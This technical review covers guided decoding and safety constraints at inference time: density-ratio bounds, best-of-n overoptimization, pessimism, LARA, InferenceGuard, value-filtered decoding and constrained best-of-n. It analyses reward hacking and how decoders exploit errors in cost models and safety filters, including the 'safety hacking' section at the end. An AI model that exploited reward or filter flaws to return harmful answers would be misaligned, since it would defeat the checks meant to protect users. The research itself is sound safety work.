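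A decoder can also enforce a cap M on the density ratio without relying on the scorer. At every step it has both the base and the guided probability of each candidate token, so it can keep a running total S of the log ratios of guided to base probability for the tokens it has chosen. Before each draw, it lowers λ until no candidate's log ratio exceeds log M − S. This is always possible, because every log ratio is zero at λ = 0. The total for a finished answer is then at most log M, so its density ratio is at most M.

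With M = 10, the harm rate on the running prompt stays at or below 1 in 1,000 for any scorer and any answer length. But if guidance uses up the allowance early, it has little influence on the rest of the answer. With the same M, a longer answer also gets less guidance per token, so this approach suits applications where a few early choices matter most, such as whether to refuse.

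## Guarantees when the reward model is only partly wrong

The limits so far cap the harm that any reward could cause, so they don't depend on what the reward model gets right. Most theoretical work on guided decoding instead studies how much true quality is lost when the reward model is accurate on average over the base model's outputs. The results explain why stronger guidance often improves answers and then makes them worse, and they have led to several new decoding methods. They are much less informative about an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 samples.

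Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) documented the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained weaker reward models on its preferences. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) summarize how best-of-n performance first improves and then declines as n grows.

### Average error and coverage

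Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain this pattern with a simple model. For a fixed prompt, each answer y has a true reward r*(y), which the decoder never sees, and a score r(y) from the reward model. Both lie between 0 and R. The reward model's *average squared error* over base outputs is

E = Σ π0(y) · (r(y) − r*(y))²

The decoder can draw answers from the base model and look up their scores and base probabilities. Its *regret* is the average true reward of a better policy, called the comparator, minus the average true reward of its own output. The comparator could be a policy that always answers correctly.

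Regret depends on how well the base model covers the comparator's answers. Here, the coverage coefficient C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base model, averaged over the comparator's answers. If 1% of base answers are correct and the comparator samples only from those, C is 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that no decoder can avoid a loss that grows with C. For any decoder and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which

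regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · E)

For example, suppose the base model's answers fall into C equally likely groups, and the reward model gives them all the same score. The true reward is higher than this score by d in one group and equal to it in the others, so the average squared error E is d²/C. A comparator that always answers from the better group has coverage coefficient C and gains d, which equals √(C · E). The scores don't distinguish the groups, so for at least one choice of the better group, the decoder answers from that group at most 1/C of the time. It then falls short of the comparator by nearly d, however many samples it draws.

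The same coefficient also limits the reward model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error over any policy's outputs is at most √(C · E), where C is now that policy's coefficient. The reward model therefore keeps most of its average accuracy on the outputs of a policy close to the base model.

### Why best-of-n improves and then degrades

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that once n is somewhat larger than C, regret is at most a constant times

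R · C · log(R/√E) / n + √(n · E)

The first term falls as n grows, because more draws make the candidates more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term rises because best-of-n has a density-ratio cap of n. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most n, and the reward model's average error over the selected outputs can reach √(n · E).

Suppose the reward model is exact except that it gives the top score to a set of worthless answers with a total base probability of 1 in 1,000. Best-of-10 returns one of them about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward models differ only in the true quality of their top-ranked fraction δ of answers, their best-of-n results differ by at most R · (1 − (1 − δ)^n). A test with n far below 1/δ can therefore hardly detect a flaw in that fraction.

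Even with the best choice of n, the bound for best-of-n is larger than the unavoidable loss. With R = 1, C = 10 and E = 0.0001, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is smallest near n = 160, where it is about 0.19. The unavoidable loss is of order √(C · E), or about 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that a tighter analysis can't always close this gap, because in some cases the loss of best-of-n is at least proportional to the cube root of E, whatever n is. The gap closes, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the comparator's density ratio is capped at M and n is slightly larger than M.

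### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-n, the number of samples also controls how far the output can move from the base model. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called *inference-time pessimism*. It aims for the policy that maximizes

(average score under π) − (β/2) · (C(π) − 1)

where C(π) is the guided policy's coverage coefficient, so the penalty is proportional to the chi-squared divergence. The solution is

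π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − t)/β)

with the threshold t chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that scores below t is never returned. Above t, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under exponential tilting it rises exponentially.

The decoder samples from this policy in four steps:

1. It draws N base answers, scores them, and finds the t for which the average of max(0, (r − t)/β) over these answers is 1.
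2. It draws N new answers.
3. It goes through them in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight, max(0, (r − t)/β), divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts.
4. If it accepts none, it returns one further base sample.

Once the number of samples N reaches roughly R/β times a logarithm, the regret is at most a constant times √(C · E) + βC + E/β. Drawing more samples than that only makes the sampling more exact, so the guarantee never gets worse. Setting β = √(E/C) reduces the bound to the unavoidable √(C · E), up to a constant, but a developer usually doesn't know C and E.

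This policy also has a density-ratio cap that holds for any reward, which follows from the formula. Since max(0, x) is at least x, the requirement that the weights average 1 implies that t is at least r̄ − β, where r̄ is the base model's average score. No ratio can then exceed

M = 1 + (r_max − r̄)/β ≤ 1 + R/β

With β = R/10, the cap is at most 11, so the harm rate on the running prompt is at most 0.11%. Exponential tilting with the same β can reach a harm rate of 69%. Estimating t from samples changes the cap slightly, but the fallback used when the decoder accepts nothing matters more. Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-N answer in their experiments, which leaves only the much weaker cap of N.

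### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, with 8,192 samples per problem and four reward models. The table covers two of the base models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, and gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to each.

| Reward model (parameters) | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
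|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| Armo-RM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism prevented the losses caused by the weakest reward model, but it gave up some of the gains from the strongest. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. They also point out that answers on this benchmark are either right or wrong. A policy that samples evenly from the correct answers has a density ratio capped at its coverage coefficient, and in that case their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

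Sriraman and Block dispute the choice of goal. They measure success by the win rate against the base model, because most reward models learn from comparisons and so the numerical size of a reward means little. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their own variant. Their variant is the quantilizer, since the policy that solves their penalized problem samples from the top 1/M of base answers. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows either.

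The win rate is the less suitable measure for safety because a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block note that a small set of answers with a very high reward, which drives the earlier lower bounds, barely changes the win rate. The same is true of a small set of very harmful answers.

### Hedging on the score

Khalaf and colleagues keep the usual selection methods and tune how strongly those methods select. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true rewards, and converts the scores to percentiles. It then finds the setting at which slightly stronger selection stops raising the average true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which true reward and score percentile are uncorrelated among the selected answers. The true rewards can come from a stronger judge that takes too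 much compute to run on every request.

They also recommend best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with a random number of draws, because a single parameter controls it and it closely approximates exponential tilting. If base scores are uniformly distributed and both methods reach the same average score, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. HedgeTune can therefore find a point close to the best trade-off between score and KL divergence without sampling from the tilted policy.

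In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the reward model's ranking within the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n averaged about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test with small reward models trained on noisy labels, tuning found the point where performance peaked before declining. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which reproduces the base model.

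Tuning is reliable only if there is a single peak. The true reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that any bounded true reward has at most one. Suppose that the only correct answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and those in the top 0.1%. The accuracy of best-of-n then rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% near n = 45, and exceeds 99% by n = 5,000. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than a plot of true reward against score percentile. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers scored.

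Even a perfectly tuned hedge can permit a large increase in rare harm. On the running prompt, let the true reward equal the score percentile for harmless answers, and let the reward model rank all harmful answers at the top although their true reward is 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · (1 − ε)^(n+1)

which is highest at about n = 100, where the harm rate is 1%, a hundred times the base rate. The hedge has worked as intended, because a 1% chance of a worthless answer is a fair price for much better answers the rest of the time. If a harmful answer instead cost 1,000 times the reward range, the best n would be 2. The tuning depends on the severity assigned to harm, and on having harmful answers in the calibration set.

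Direct evidence on safety is scarce. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar and colleagues (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision and 60 test cases. No single guidance strength gave both the largest number of safe task completions and the fewest constraint violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the improvement modest.

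### Penalizing atypical answers

Yu and colleagues lower the reward model's score for answers that differ from the base model's typical ones. They train a small network on typical base-model answers to predict the reward model's internal features. At decoding time, they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score, then choose the answer with the highest adjusted score. The method, which they call *caution*, assumes that reward models make their worst errors on unusual answers and that the small network predicts the features of those answers poorly.

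Yu and colleagues prove that the method works in a simplified setting, which they present as an aid to intuition, not a realistic model of language. Answers are points drawn from a normal distribution, and both the true reward and the score are linear functions of the point. Only a few directions affect the true reward. The score agrees with the true reward along those directions but may differ from it along all the others. Under further conditions on the predictor, the method's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n), and the ratio of its true reward to that of the best available candidate approaches 1.

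In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers and the OASST reward model scored them. They trained the predictor on GSM8K only. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy over all n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
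| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline, but part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was wordy, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model, which suggests that this reward model was a poor guide there. The larger predictor networks reproduced the features more closely but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well.

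Yu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to safety but did not test this. An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples is rare for its prompt, but its text may still look ordinary. If the base model almost always refuses a dangerous request, the rare compliant answer resembles the helpful answers to thousands of other prompts. A predictor trained on those prompts might score the refusal as more unusual. The cap of n still applies in that case.

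### Reward shaping as a game

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* addresses the opposite problem, in which the reward is right but guidance is too weak to overcome the base model's tendencies. It treats decoding as a Stackelberg game. The leader moves first by choosing a reward between 0 and B for the decoder, which follows by exponential tilting. The leader aims to maximize the average of the user's own reward, which can differ from the reward given to the decoder.

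The best choice is a threshold that assigns B to every answer whose user reward is above m and 0 to every answer below it. At the optimum, m equals the guided policy's average user reward. Giving an answer more probability raises this average only if the answer's user reward is above the average, so the best choice boosts those answers as much as the limit allows and does not boost the others. The developer can estimate m from base model samples, and in practice uses a smooth version of the threshold.

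Suppose user rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with B = 1 and λ = 5. Tilting with the original reward gives an average of 0.81. The optimal threshold is 0.92, so the shaped reward raises the average to 0.92. The density ratio has the same cap under both rewards, e^5 or about 148, but the shaped reward brings it closer to that cap, raising the ratio for a top-ranked answer from 5.0 to 12.2. If the harmful answers on the running prompt are mistakenly given top scores, their rate rises from 0.05% under the original reward to 0.12% under the shaped one.

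The theory assumes that the user's reward is correct, so it does not protect against this mistake. In one setting, shaping raised the average reward of ARGS from 3.23 to 3.33, compared with 2.76 for the base model. GPT-4 rated the shaped method's answers at least as good as those of the unshaped methods in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the advantage may be small.

### A tiny average error can include every harmful answer

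The guarantees above, apart from the caps, depend on the reward model's accuracy over base outputs. The largest possible error on any one answer is R, so on the running prompt the harmful answers can contribute at most

ε · R² = 0.0001 · R²

to the average squared error. A reward model that is exact on every harmless answer and as wrong as possible on every harmful one has a root-mean-square error of just 1% of the reward range.

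The reward model with the lower average error can therefore be the less safe one. With R = 1, suppose that one reward model is off by 0.10 on every answer, for an average squared error of 0.01. Another is off by 0.09 on harmless answers but gives every harmful answer the top score when it deserves the bottom one. Its average squared error is lower, at 0.0082. Such a flaw is even harder to detect by comparing pairs of answers. A reward model that gets every comparison between a harmful and a harmless answer backwards makes only about 2 such mistakes in 10,000 random pairs, and people who label preference data disagree with one another far more often than that.

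Pessimism has the same weakness, because its ideal setting allows larger departures from the base model as the measured error shrinks. With E = 0.0001, R = 1 and C = 4, the ideal β is 0.005, the cap is 201, and the harm rate on the running prompt can reach 2%. The quality guarantee still holds, because it allows a loss of order √(C · E) = 0.02, and a 2% chance of losing the whole reward range is an expected loss of 0.02.

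In principle, a small enough average error protects against harm. The share of harmful answers that the reward model overrates by at least half the range is at most 4E/(εR²). Keeping this share below a tenth requires an average squared error of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ R², or a root-mean-square error of at most 0.16% of the range. Measuring the error on harmful answers separately would be easier, but collecting 100 of them from the base model would take about a million samples for this one prompt. A developer would probably have to write them or elicit them with other prompts, and the reward model's errors on those answers may differ from its errors on the base model's own.

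## Adding an explicit safety constraint to decoding

A developer who doesn't trust a helpfulness reward to keep answers safe can score harm separately and limit it during decoding. The need for such a limit depends on how much safety a model loses when helpfulness alone guides it, and few papers have measured this on models with safety training. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) report baselines for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training, and Alpaca-7B, which hasn't. They guided both models with two unconstrained methods, ARGS and RE-Control, on prompts from the safety benchmark PKU-SafeRLHF. RE-Control adjusts a model's internal activations using a learned value network.

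A separate *cost model* gave higher scores to more harmful text. The safety rate is the share of answers whose total cost stayed within a fixed budget.

| Model | Guidance | Average reward | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.89% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | RE-Control | 5.90 | −2.90 | 75.9% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | ARGS | 6.72 | −2.59 | 78.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% |
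| Alpaca-7B | RE-Control | 6.20 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | ARGS | 6.74 | 1.47 | 28.19% |

On the safety-trained model, ARGS slightly raised both the average cost, which suggests more harm, and the safety rate, which suggests less. RE-Control barely changed anything, including the reward it was meant to raise. These figures show no sign that ordinary helpfulness guidance destroys safety training, but they could not reveal a change in rare harms. If the rate of a harm rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the safety rate would fall by only 0.09 percentage points.

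Measured harm can also depend on the judge. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applied best-of-20 to an instruction-tuned Llama model with no separate safety training. When answers were chosen for helpfulness alone, a cost model rated them highly harmful, but GPT-4o-mini rated them about as harmless as answers chosen with a safety penalty. All of these tests used ordinary helpfulness rewards. A deliberately inverted reward could do much more damage, up to the worst-case limits derived earlier.

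### A limit on average cost

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA, takes the constraint that Safe RLHF imposes during training and applies it at decoding time. It looks for the policy that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, subject to

average cost ≤ τ

where the average runs over prompts as well as answers.

The method puts a price ν ≥ 0 on each unit of cost. (The paper writes λ for this price.) For a fixed price, the problem is the familiar KL-penalized one with r(y) − ν · cost(y) in place of the reward, so its solution is exponential tilting with this augmented reward. Substituting the solution back into the objective leaves a function of the price alone:

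g(ν) = β · (average over prompts of log Z) + ντ, with Z = Σ π0(y) · e^((r(y) − ν · cost(y))/β)

The best Lagrange multiplier is the one that minimizes g. Finding it is the *dual problem*, which replaces a search over all possible policies with a search over one number. The two searches give the same answer as long as some policy has an average cost strictly below τ.

A simple binary search can find the Lagrange multiplier at which the tilted policy's average cost equals τ, because raising the multiplier never raises the average cost. This holds because the slope of g is τ minus the average cost, and the derivative of that slope is the variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative. If the policy already meets the limit with a multiplier of zero, the multiplier stays at zero.

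To estimate the penalty weight, the developer samples answers from the base model once and reweights them for each candidate weight. The experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To guard against differences between these prompts and real use, the paper recalculated the weight on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. The limits it tested for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B included the following:

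| Limit τ | Price ν | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The measured cost met every feasible limit, and the penalty weight on cost rose steeply as the limit approached the lowest cost selection could reach. These results support the calibration better than the accompanying theorem does. The theorem bounds the error in the estimated weight, but the bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the rewards and costs. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1, and weights up to 2, it would take about 670 billion answers per prompt to keep the theorem's bound on one source of sampling error in the average cost below 0.1. The theory also describes exponential tilting, which best-of-20 only approximates.

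A limit on average cost is a weak limit on harm. Suppose that no answer costs less than c_min and that every harmful answer costs at least c_harm. If p is the overall harm rate, the average cost is at least p · c_harm + (1 − p) · c_min, so

p ≤ (τ − c_min) / (c_harm − c_min)

With c_min = −5, c_harm = 0 and τ = −4, the limit allows up to 20% of answers to be harmful. Lowering this to 1 in 1,000 would require τ = −4.995, which leaves almost no room for any answer above the minimum cost. A prompt that makes up 1% of traffic could also produce a harmful answer every time while the average stays within the limit of −4.

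Token-by-token methods such as ARGS and controlled decoding can also use this weight on the safety penalty, but the paper calls this version a heuristic without a guarantee, because these methods don't reproduce the tilted distribution over whole answers.

The main comparison used 1,024 test prompts and scored the responses with separate reward and cost models. Among the decoding methods, best-of-20 with the calibrated weight on cost had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better still. The token-by-token methods were less harmful than the unguided model but also less helpful.

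GPT-4o-mini's ratings for best-of-20 hardly changed with the weight on the safety penalty. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini merging helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality. Its two ratings have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. This is plausible, but the ratings would also be flat if answers with lower cost scores weren't noticeably safer.

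### A cost budget for every answer

InferenceGuard, the method of Ji and colleagues, limits the cost of each answer instead of the average. An answer starts with a budget d, and each token's cost reduces what remains. Apart from a small discount for later tokens, the remaining budget after t tokens is

d − (cost of token 1 + … + cost of token t)

The decoder includes the remaining safety budget in its state, along with the text so far. When the budget is used up, the objective assigns an infinite penalty. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard dynamic programming methods can handle.

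The safety theorem follows from the infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. A policy with a positive probability of exceeding it has an infinite expected penalty, so if the best policy's expected penalty is finite, that policy stays within the budget almost surely (with probability one). The theorem requires at least one policy that never exceeds the budget, and a policy that always gives a short refusal would probably qualify.

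This guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which no decoder can compute for a language model. It also doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the base model. Because the objective has no KL penalty and each token fully determines the next state, an optimal policy can return the highest-reward answer that fits the budget. If the cost model wrongly placed a harmful answer within the budget and the reward model ranked it first, that policy could return it every time.

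In practice, InferenceGuard runs a search. In the main experiments, it sampled 128 continuations of 32 tokens, kept the best quarter, extended those, and repeated this up to a length of 128 tokens. A small network called a critic uses the model's internal states to predict whether each unfinished answer will end with any budget left and how good the finished answer will be. The search gives a large finite penalty to candidates that the critic predicts will be unsafe. If all candidates fail, the search tries again and bans the tokens that the failed candidates used at each position. If the last attempt also fails, it continues with the candidates it has.

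The running system therefore has neither the theorem's guarantee nor a small density-ratio cap. Even without retries or bans, if each surviving candidate gets four continuations per round, an answer can become up to 128 × 4³ = 8,192 times as likely as under the base model. This cap would allow a harm rate of 82% on the running prompt if the cost model missed the harmful answers.

However, the method works well when measured by its own cost model. The table compares it with methods that select by reward minus a fixed penalty on cost, both with and without budget tracking.

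| Method | Alpaca-7B, average cost | Alpaca-7B, safety rate | Beaver-7B-v3, average cost | Beaver-7B-v3, safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-200, fixed penalty | −0.72 | 54.2% | −3.62 | 85.8% |
| Best-of-200, budget | 0.67 | 60.1% | −2.98 | 97.8% |
| Beam search, fixed penalty | −1.02 | 50.2% | −4.21 | 87.4% |
| Beam search, budget | 0.64 | 58.9% | −2.94 | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.0% | −2.94 | 100% |

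These results show how differently the two kinds of constraint behave. For both best-of-200 and beam search, the fixed penalty gave the lower average cost, but tracking the budget kept more answers within it. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding the decoder for making safe answers even safer, which lowers the average without preventing violations. (Ji and colleagues set the penalty by hand, so this is not a test of LARA's calibrated price.)

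The average reward rose along with safety, from 5.83 to 10.27 on Beaver-7B-v3. Answers took much longer to generate, at 39 seconds instead of 1.2 on Beaver-7B-v3 and 71 seconds instead of 1.1 on Alpaca-7B.

The search can fall short of the theorem, as it did for the 9% of Alpaca answers that exceeded the budget. Even if the 100% result on Beaver-7B-v3 covers all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, it is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average failure rate of up to 9 in 10,000. The same cost model also guided the search and graded its answers, so the 100% measures how often the answers stayed within the budget according to that model.

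The argument for tracking the budget assumes that the cost model never assigns negative costs, so an answer can't recover budget it has used. But the average costs in the experiments are mostly negative. With such a cost model, a long harmless passage can increase the remaining budget, leaving room for a harmful passage later.

### Keeping only tokens that are likely to end safely

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, block unsafe tokens and leave the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. Let V(s) be the probability that the base model completes the unfinished answer s safely. This is the value function from before, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. At each step, the decoder keeps only the tokens z for which V(s,z), the value after adding z, is at least a threshold c:

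π_c(z|s) = π0(z|s) / Z_c(s) if V(s,z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z_c(s) is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's of any next-token distribution that assigns probability only to those tokens.

With exact values, filtering can't make answers less safe on average. The proof works backward from the end of the answer. Let V_c(s) be the probability of a safe ending when the filtered policy completes s. For a finished answer, V_c and V are both 1 or both 0. Now suppose that V_c is at least V for every prefix one token longer than s. Then

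V_c(s) = Σ π_c(z|s) · V_c(s,z) ≥ Σ π_c(z|s) · V(s,z) ≥ Σ π0(z|s) · V(s,z) = V(s)

The first inequality uses the assumption about longer prefixes. The second holds because the filter removes only tokens with values below c and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, so the average value cannot fall. The final equality is the martingale property. Repeating this step for shorter prefixes until we reach the prompt shows that the filtered policy is at least as safe as the base model.

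Once a token has passed the filter, the filter also leaves at least one token available at every later step. The value of a prefix is the average of its extensions' values, so if a prefix has a value of at least c, at least one of its extensions does too.

With exact values, any threshold above zero excludes every unsafe answer, which is a much stronger guarantee than "no worse than the base model". This is because the value after the last token is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. In the earlier example, harm requires four bad choices in a row, each with a 10% chance. The probability of a safe ending starts at 0.9999 and falls to 0.999, 0.99, 0.9 and finally 0 as the bad choices accumulate. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the fourth bad choice and reduces the harm rate to zero. Token-by-token reweighting with the same exact values and λ = 5 would leave a harm rate of about 1 in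 2 million. But exact values require a perfect judge of finished answers, and a decoder with such a judge could simply discard every unsafe answer and draw again.

### How often the filter interferes needlessly

The advantage of filtering during generation is that it can leave most safe answers alone. An intervention is needless if the base model's answer would have ended safely but its value fell below c along the way. For a prompt with base harm rate ε, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe answers affected is at most

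c/(1 − c) · ε/(1 − ε)

The proof follows the ratio

S = (probability of the text so far among harmful answers) / (probability of the text so far among safe answers)

By Bayes' rule, S equals (1 − V)/V times (1 − ε)/ε, so S is high when V is low. S starts at 1, and its average over the next token of safe answers equals its current value, because the probabilities in the denominator cancel and the remaining ones sum to one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity with these properties ever reaches a level x is at most 1/x. Setting x to the value of S at which V equals c gives the bound.

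On the running prompt, the constraint affects at most 0.01% of safe answers at c = 0.5 and at most 1% at c = 0.99. On a prompt where the base model is harmful 16% of the time, the limit on affected safe answers is 19% at c = 0.5. Once c reaches 0.84, the base model's safety rate on that prompt, the limit is 100% and so rules nothing out.

This argument fails for a learned scorer, because its prediction at one token need not equal the average of its possible predictions at the next. *Conformal calibration* solves this by setting the threshold from data. The developer collects base answers judged safe, records the lowest predicted value each one reaches, and sets the threshold so that only about a share α of these answers would have triggered the filter. With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, the threshold is the 43rd-lowest recorded value. If new safe answers come from the same source as the calibration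 answers, the chance of a needless intervention is at most α.

This holds for any scorer, however inaccurate, so it guarantees nothing about harm. A scorer that produced random numbers would satisfy it while catching harmful answers no more often than safe ones. The filter can also have little effect when α is small. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, 84% of the base model's answers were harmless. The share of harmless answers was 83% at α = 5%, a difference well within sampling error, and rose to about 94% at α = 45% and 96% at α = 65%.

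### Comparisons with reweighting and ARGS

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, controlled decoding, and CARDS, which aims for the same kind of reweighted distribution as controlled decoding but does so by accepting or rejecting candidate tokens. All the methods used the same learned scorer. At similar levels of safety, the filter's answers were much closer to the base model's, partly because many were identical to them, while the other methods changed every answer. The filter's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about the same as the other methods' or somewhat better on two datasets, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

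They also argue that a filter tolerates scoring errors better. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token's value across the threshold c, whereas under reweighting every error changes the probabilities slightly. This helps when values lie far from c, but if most of the probability belongs to tokens with values near c, a small error can change almost the entire distribution. Under reweighting, a scoring error of η shifts at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability in one step, or about 5% at λ = 5 and η = 0.02.

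The experimental support for this claim is weaker than it first appears. With random noise added to the scores, the filter had a higher harmlessness rate than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings, but its rate was already higher on all three datasets before noise was added. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest amount of noise lowered the filter's rate from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, which is too low for either the scores or the noise to change the odds between two tokens very much. Each rate also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

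The implementation also departs from the theory by drawing at most 40 candidate tokens per step. If none pass, it uses the one with the highest predicted value, even though that value is below c. The fallback rate was under 10% in most settings but about 70% on HH-RLHF at α = 85%.

Some answers became less safe. In one example, the base model declined to answer a question about an improvised weapon, but the filter intervened partway through and the new continuation began to describe the weapon. This can't happen with exact values, so it must come from errors in the scorer.

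### Combining the filter with another reward

A developer may want to use the filter for safety and a separate reward to choose the most helpful of the remaining tokens. With exact values, every unsafe answer still has probability zero however the decoder reweights the tokens that pass, and the decoder always has at least one token to choose from.

The improvement proof no longer holds, because its second inequality requires the tokens that pass the filter to keep their base-model proportions, and a reward can shift probability toward the lowest-value tokens among them. A filter with exact values corrects for this later by blocking the tokens that complete an unsafe answer, but one that uses a learned scorer may fail to block them.

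Suppose the scorer is right about the first three choices in the four-choice example but doesn't distinguish between the two options for the fourth, giving both a value of 0.9 after three bad choices. That is the correct average, so the scorer is well calibrated. At c = 0.5, the filter blocks nothing. With base-model proportions, the harm rate stays at 1 in 10,000, as the improvement result would suggest. But if a reward for detailed answers happens to raise the chance of each bad choice from 10% to 50%, the harm rate becomes 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, which is 625 times the base rate.

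A weaker guarantee still holds if the values are exact up to some point and the base model then finishes the answer without guidance. In that case, the chance of harm is at most 1 − c, because every prefix that passes has a value of at least c. Limiting that chance to 1 in 1,000 requires c = 0.999. The scorers that Einbinder and colleagues trained are far too inaccurate for such a threshold, because their predictions differed from observed safety rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

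### What the cost models and safety labels measure

LARA and InferenceGuard limit the score of a learned cost model, and the filter's improvement theorem assumes exact knowledge of whether each answer is safe. In the filter experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both labeled the training answers and judged the results. After the researchers revised its instructions to improve agreement, it agreed with them on 256 of 280 examples, or 91.4%. An error rate of nearly 9% is large compared with many of the safety differences the experiments report.

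In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the cost model from Safe RLHF, the same project that Ji and colleagues took their cost model from. The cost model classified 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model as safe. Human experts judged 8 of those 94 (8.5%) unsafe. The cost model also rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe.

Many of these rejections seem to occur because the cost model is sensitive to individual words. For example, it gave a high harm score to an answer that called social engineering dangerous and advised against it. Training on comparisons may be part of the cause. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the loss still pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. In addition, k answers produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k direct safety labels.

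Pandit and colleagues were arguing for a replacement cost model, trained directly on safety labels, and they tested both models on prompts from their own collection. The replacement accepted 786 of the same answers, far more than the original, but the experts judged 9.2% of those unsafe. The collection includes jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so neither figure predicts the error rate in ordinary use. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 accepted answers to the running prompt is harmful, people would have to check about 30,000 of them and find none harmful.

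## How ranking by reward exploits a safety filter's mistakes

In *constrained best-of-n*, the decoder draws n answers from the base model, discards those a safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. If none remain, it returns a fixed refusal. The filter lets some harmful answers through, and the reward model affects how often the decoder returns one of them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term *safety hacking* for cases where the decoder returns an unsafe answer that passed the learned filter.

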